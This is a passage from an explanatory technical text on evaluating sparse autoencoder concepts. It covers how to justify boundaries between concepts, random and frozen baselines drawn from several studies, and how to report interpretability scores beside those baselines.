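Some splits reveal a difference that a broader concept hides. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that responds to "bank" in both its senses and, in a larger SAE, splits into two homogeneous latents, one for "investment bank" and one for "river bank". The boundary between them is clear because few texts use the word in a sense between the two. The larger SAE might instead produce latents that respond to the token "bank" in any context, which wouldn't separate the senses.

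Labels chosen by people can also be too broad. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) divides photographs into patches, embeds them with a network trained without labels and clusters them. In a collection of everyday scenes, the method found one concept for human faces and another for skiers, although the dataset labels both as "person". Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a face and a whole body look very different and mean different things. Their examples support that view, but they didn't test patches between the two, such as a close-up of a skier's head.

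SegDiscover also has a partial remedy for arbitrary cuts. It first makes many small clusters with k-means, then joins those whose centres are connected, so the final groups can differ in size. On the same scenes, starting with 100 clusters and merging them into 27 gave the correct label for 57.9% of pixels, compared with 50.1% when it started with 27. But the user still sets the final number. If the user chose four, the same steps would again split the evenly spread reviews into four groups.

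### What makes a cut non-arbitrary?

A boundary can be justified by a gap in the data, by its stability, by a difference in the model's behaviour or by a stated purpose, and each of these reasons needs its own check.

| Reason for the boundary | Check | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the data | Compare the number of fresh excerpts near the boundary with the numbers inside the groups | The gap may come from the way someone collected the excerpts |
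| Stability | Repeat the analysis with new samples, random starts and numbers of concepts | An arbitrary cut can return every time if the number of concepts stays the same |
| The model's behaviour | Change an excerpt gradually and look for a jump in the output | The jump may occur in one task and not in others |
| A stated purpose | Name the decision that depends on the boundary before forming the groups | A useful boundary may play no part in the model |

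In the example at the start of this section, about 100 reviews lie within 0.05 of the boundary at 0.25, the same as around any other point away from the ends. In the collection with two separate groups, none lie within 0.05 of the boundary at 0.5. With real embeddings, a tester can measure each excerpt's position along the line between two centres. The excerpts should be new, because in hundreds of dimensions an algorithm can find a direction in which the original excerpts have a gap by chance. Even a real gap may reflect the collection more than the model, since there will be few reviews in between if mostly delighted and furious customers write them.

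The model's behaviour can justify some boundaries but not others. A classifier that calls a review "negative" above 0.5 treats 0.499 and 0.501 differently, so the middle boundary of the four groups matters to its output, unlike those at 0.25 and 0.75. With k = 5, no boundary falls at 0.5. In other cases, the output may have no jump that would justify a boundary. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an embedding gradually from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

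A purpose can justify a boundary even when scores are spread evenly along the scale. A company with enough staff to call a quarter of its unhappy customers may reasonably call those whose reviews score 0.75 or higher. If it hires more people, it can lower the boundary to 0.6 without having learned anything new about the reviews.

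## Do randomly generated concepts pass the same tests?

The lowest useful comparison for an intruder test or a description score is the score a judge would get by guessing, and almost any real pattern in the data is enough to beat it. A random baseline is harder to beat. Researchers repeat the whole procedure with one part of the learning replaced by chance, then run the same test on the new concepts. If these score as well as the originals, the original score is no evidence that the replaced part mattered.

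What a baseline can show depends on which part is random.

| Baseline | What is random | What can still produce a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The weights of the model under study | The texts themselves, and a fully trained SAE |
| Frozen decoder | The direction of each latent | A trained model, and an encoder that learns when each latent should activate |
| Frozen encoder | The direction along which each latent reads an embedding | A trained model, a learned activation threshold and a learned decoder |
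| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting direction of each latent, which can turn by up to 37 degrees | A trained model, a learned encoder and partly learned directions |
| Shuffled embeddings | The way the numbers in an embedding combine | The range of values each number takes, and a fully trained SAE |

The encoder matters most for semantic homogeneity because it determines which excerpts activate a latent. Training still shapes the encoder when the decoder is frozen, so the resulting groups of excerpts are far from random.

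### Concepts from an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of them. One version was the model before any training. Two others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and only one of these kept the trained token vectors. As a control, the team also ran the trained model with each token's vector replaced by a new random one every time the token occurred, so the vectors no longer identified the tokens.

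For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near the guessing rate. In the smallest models, the random versions scored further below the trained ones. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

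The latents themselves differed more than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to a single token has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random ones and showed no such rise. The control had high entropy and poor descriptions, so entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract meaning. The trained model differed in having some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

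The examples show why a random model can score so well. One of its latents responds to "Stark" in the names of the Starkville orchestra, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. Another responds to "trainers" meaning tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. It would be easy to match these excerpts to the description "the word 'trainers'", even though the word means something different in each case.

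Entropy can also miss a real difference. One latent from the trained model responds mainly to "Development", and its three published examples all contain the phrase "Economic Development". Its entropy must be nearly as low as that of the "trainers" latent, although its excerpts have much more in common.

### Tests with known labels

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, using more kinds of test. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, both before and after the model was trained. The description score was only slightly higher for the trained model. They used detection, where the judge sees whole excerpts, which may partly explain why there was a small gap here and almost none with fuzzing.

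The trained model did clearly better on sparse probing, which picks the latent that best separates texts by a known label, such as the author's profession, and measures its accuracy. It also did better on a test of spurious correlations, which starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The tester switches off the latents most related to gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears.

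Part of the probing gap comes from the models rather than the latents. A probe that used the embeddings directly was right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so less information was available to the random model's latents. Detecting that difference is reasonable when testing what the model learned, but it doesn't measure how cleanly the SAE separated the concepts.

One test favoured the random model. It switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the comparison is misleading because these classifiers start from a lower accuracy in a random model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives another reason to discount the result. Scores on this test can fall as an SAE trains, so an untrained SAE could score higher than a trained one.

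### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B (73,728 latents) and one layer of Llama-3-8B (131,072 latents), and trained every version on the same 500 million tokens. In the main comparisons, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

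These figures come from different baselines. The table shows one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

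The interpretability score is detection accuracy on 100 texts per latent, half of which activate the latent, so guessing gives 0.5. The soft-frozen version nearly matched the trained SAE, but with a frozen encoder, which makes the choice of excerpts random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. These latents resemble the random directions in BERT, whose top examples looked as patterned as those of neurons. Most may have scored poorly here because the test included texts that activated the latent at varying strengths, so a pattern limited to the top examples wasn't enough.

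Causal editing tests whether changing a few latents can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the tester copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at these two aims, so an edit that changes nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One of these baselines explained no variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The close scores on Llama are therefore weak evidence about the latents, because hardly any edits worked for any version.

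Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well.

A gap of 0.03 is also close to the noise in these tests. When Chanin ran them repeatedly on an unchanged SAE, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 in probing, or 0.016 in description score, before the difference was reliable. The standard description test samples 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200. If most of the noise comes from which latents are drawn, their threshold for description scores would be about 0.036. The small gaps show that these tests are poor at separating trained SAEs from partly random ones, but training could still make a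 difference.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's latents, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional embeddings, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions. They trained four SAE designs on these embeddings and counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

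When features differed greatly in frequency, as they do in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Both figures can be true because a small share of features accounts for most occurrences, so an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all the rare concepts. The features' frequencies ranged evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 16 embeddings to 1 in 316,000. The most frequent 7% to 9% of features therefore accounted for 50% to 59% of all occurrences, while a feature in the middle of the range appeared about once in 2,200 embeddings.

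In an easier version with equally frequent features, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The features in both versions were independent, unlike those in language. TopK's success also didn't carry over to real data, where its frozen baselines again came close to the trained SAE. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without learning the right directions, but not how often this happens in real SAEs.

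### How can a partly random concept have one meaning?

Similar texts can have similar embeddings even in a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a model gives each word a random vector of length one and embeds an excerpt by adding up its words' vectors. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so two ten-word excerpts have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 if they share six words and about 0 if they share none. A clustering algorithm could easily group excerpts about battery drain using these embeddings, because people who complain about battery drain use many of the same words.

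A random layer preserves this kind of structure. If an embedding x is a sparse combination z of directions D, so that x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same entries of z are active, so an SAE can look for the new directions as it would have for the old ones. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may even make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more in language models.

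The frozen baselines also benefit from using embeddings from a trained model. Even with a random decoder, the encoder can learn to activate a latent on one kind of text if that helps reconstruction. Some of the best latents from these baselines respond to expressions about future events and deadlines, or to words for kindness.

The excerpts under a latent can therefore share a meaning even when a random baseline scores equally well. If every excerpt is about deadlines, they share that meaning however the latent arose. Someone who only wants to sort reviews by subject could use such a group without knowing anything about the model.

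The baselines undermine the claim that a shared meaning shows what the model learned. If an untrained model yields an equally good group, the group may only reflect which words occur in the texts. The excerpts may also share a meaning even though the latent's direction has no special role in the model, if a frozen decoder yields an equally good group. Anyone who plans to change a model by removing that direction needs separate evidence that removing it has the intended effect.

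Excerpts that share a meaning but no words are a stricter test of what the model learned. "Phone dies in 2 hours" and "battery runs out quickly" describe the same fault, but the random word vectors would give them a cosine near 0. An untrained model is much less likely to produce a concept that includes both excerpts, or a concept about tennis coaches that leaves out running shoes.

### Is the soft-frozen baseline random enough?

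The soft-frozen decoder keeps each latent at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction, but training can still turn the latent a long way towards a useful direction. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

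Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match between a soft-frozen latent and an arbitrary feature, but not a partial match of 0.6. When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which allows a turn of 18 degrees, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. With no turning allowed, the editing score fell to 0.55. The objection is therefore strongest for causal editing, where matching the trained SAE depends on partly learned directions. It hardly affects the probing result, since the fully frozen decoder scored 0.69.

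The team chose this baseline because they suspected that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random initial values. In one SAE, most directions had barely moved after 5% of training, though the explained variance had already reached 0.80 and would end at 0.86. But the published measurements of this movement stop at 10% of training, so they don't show how far the directions move by the end.

In the abstract of its first version, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version criticises the tests and explicitly doesn't reject SAEs as a method. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because a weak test can't distinguish a good SAE from a bad one.

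### What does separate trained from random concepts?

Later studies have found differences between random and trained models on tests that require more than a good description. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and again found high detection scores, but the latents didn't reappear when the SAEs were trained from a different random seed. Some latents from trained models do reappear, but many don't, so failing this test doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless.

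*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used an SAE to match corresponding symbols, for instance in libraries of formal mathematics. It then replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same width (131,072 latents) and almost the same average number of active latents per token (123 against 128). It concluded that sparsity and extra weight for rare latents couldn't explain the SAE's success without the learned latents. However, the random encoder wasn't perfectly matched to the SAE's, because it had a median of only 50 active latents and 11% of its latents never activated in the sample used to set the threshold.

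*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that in image models, SAEs with random decoders needed between 389 and 1,177 active latents on average and still reconstructed the embeddings less well than trained SAEs with fewer active latents. Comparing only reconstruction would miss the difference in the number of active latents.

Results can also depend on how the effect is measured. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) removed rarely active latents from a trained SAE and from a random dictionary, and recorded how much the language model's predictions changed. Removing the trained latents had about 0.7 times the effect of removing the random ones. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the embedding, the ratio was about 1.7. Both differences were statistically significant, and both comparisons used the same latents and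 baseline.

### Reporting a score beside its baseline

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, running every test on all of them, repeating the training where possible, and reporting the gap for each test separately. A study that makes claims about what the model learned also needs an untrained model as a baseline, which their protocol does not include.

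A useful report gives the guessing rate, the baseline score and the trained score together, along with the variation between runs and the average number of active latents. The share of the improvement over guessing that the baseline already achieves is

(baseline − guessing) / (trained − guessing)

On the headline interpretability scores, a partly random SAE reaches an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It therefore achieves (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or about 93%, of the fully trained SAE's improvement over chance. Reporting both accuracies gives readers a very different impression from reporting 0.90 alone.

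Averages like these can't show whether one particular concept is unusual. For that, the tester can compare its score with those of individual baseline concepts:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of baseline concepts and b is the number of those that score at least as high as the concept under test. If a latent scores 0.92 and 60 out of 200 baseline latents score at least that high, p is 61/201, or about 0.30. The latent's excerpts may still share a meaning, but its score is not unusual compared with the baseline. The baseline latents should activate about as often as the one under test, since rarity alone can affect a score.

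With 200 baseline concepts, the p-value can't fall below about 0.005, which is too coarse for picking individual discoveries out of thousands. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) uses a more thorough procedure on a model that classifies jets of particles. Standard SAE scores didn't separate the trained model from an untrained copy or from shuffled embeddings, so the study tested whether each latent affected the model's output, matched a known physical quantity and reappeared across seeds. It compared the results with both baselines and limited the expected share of false discoveries.
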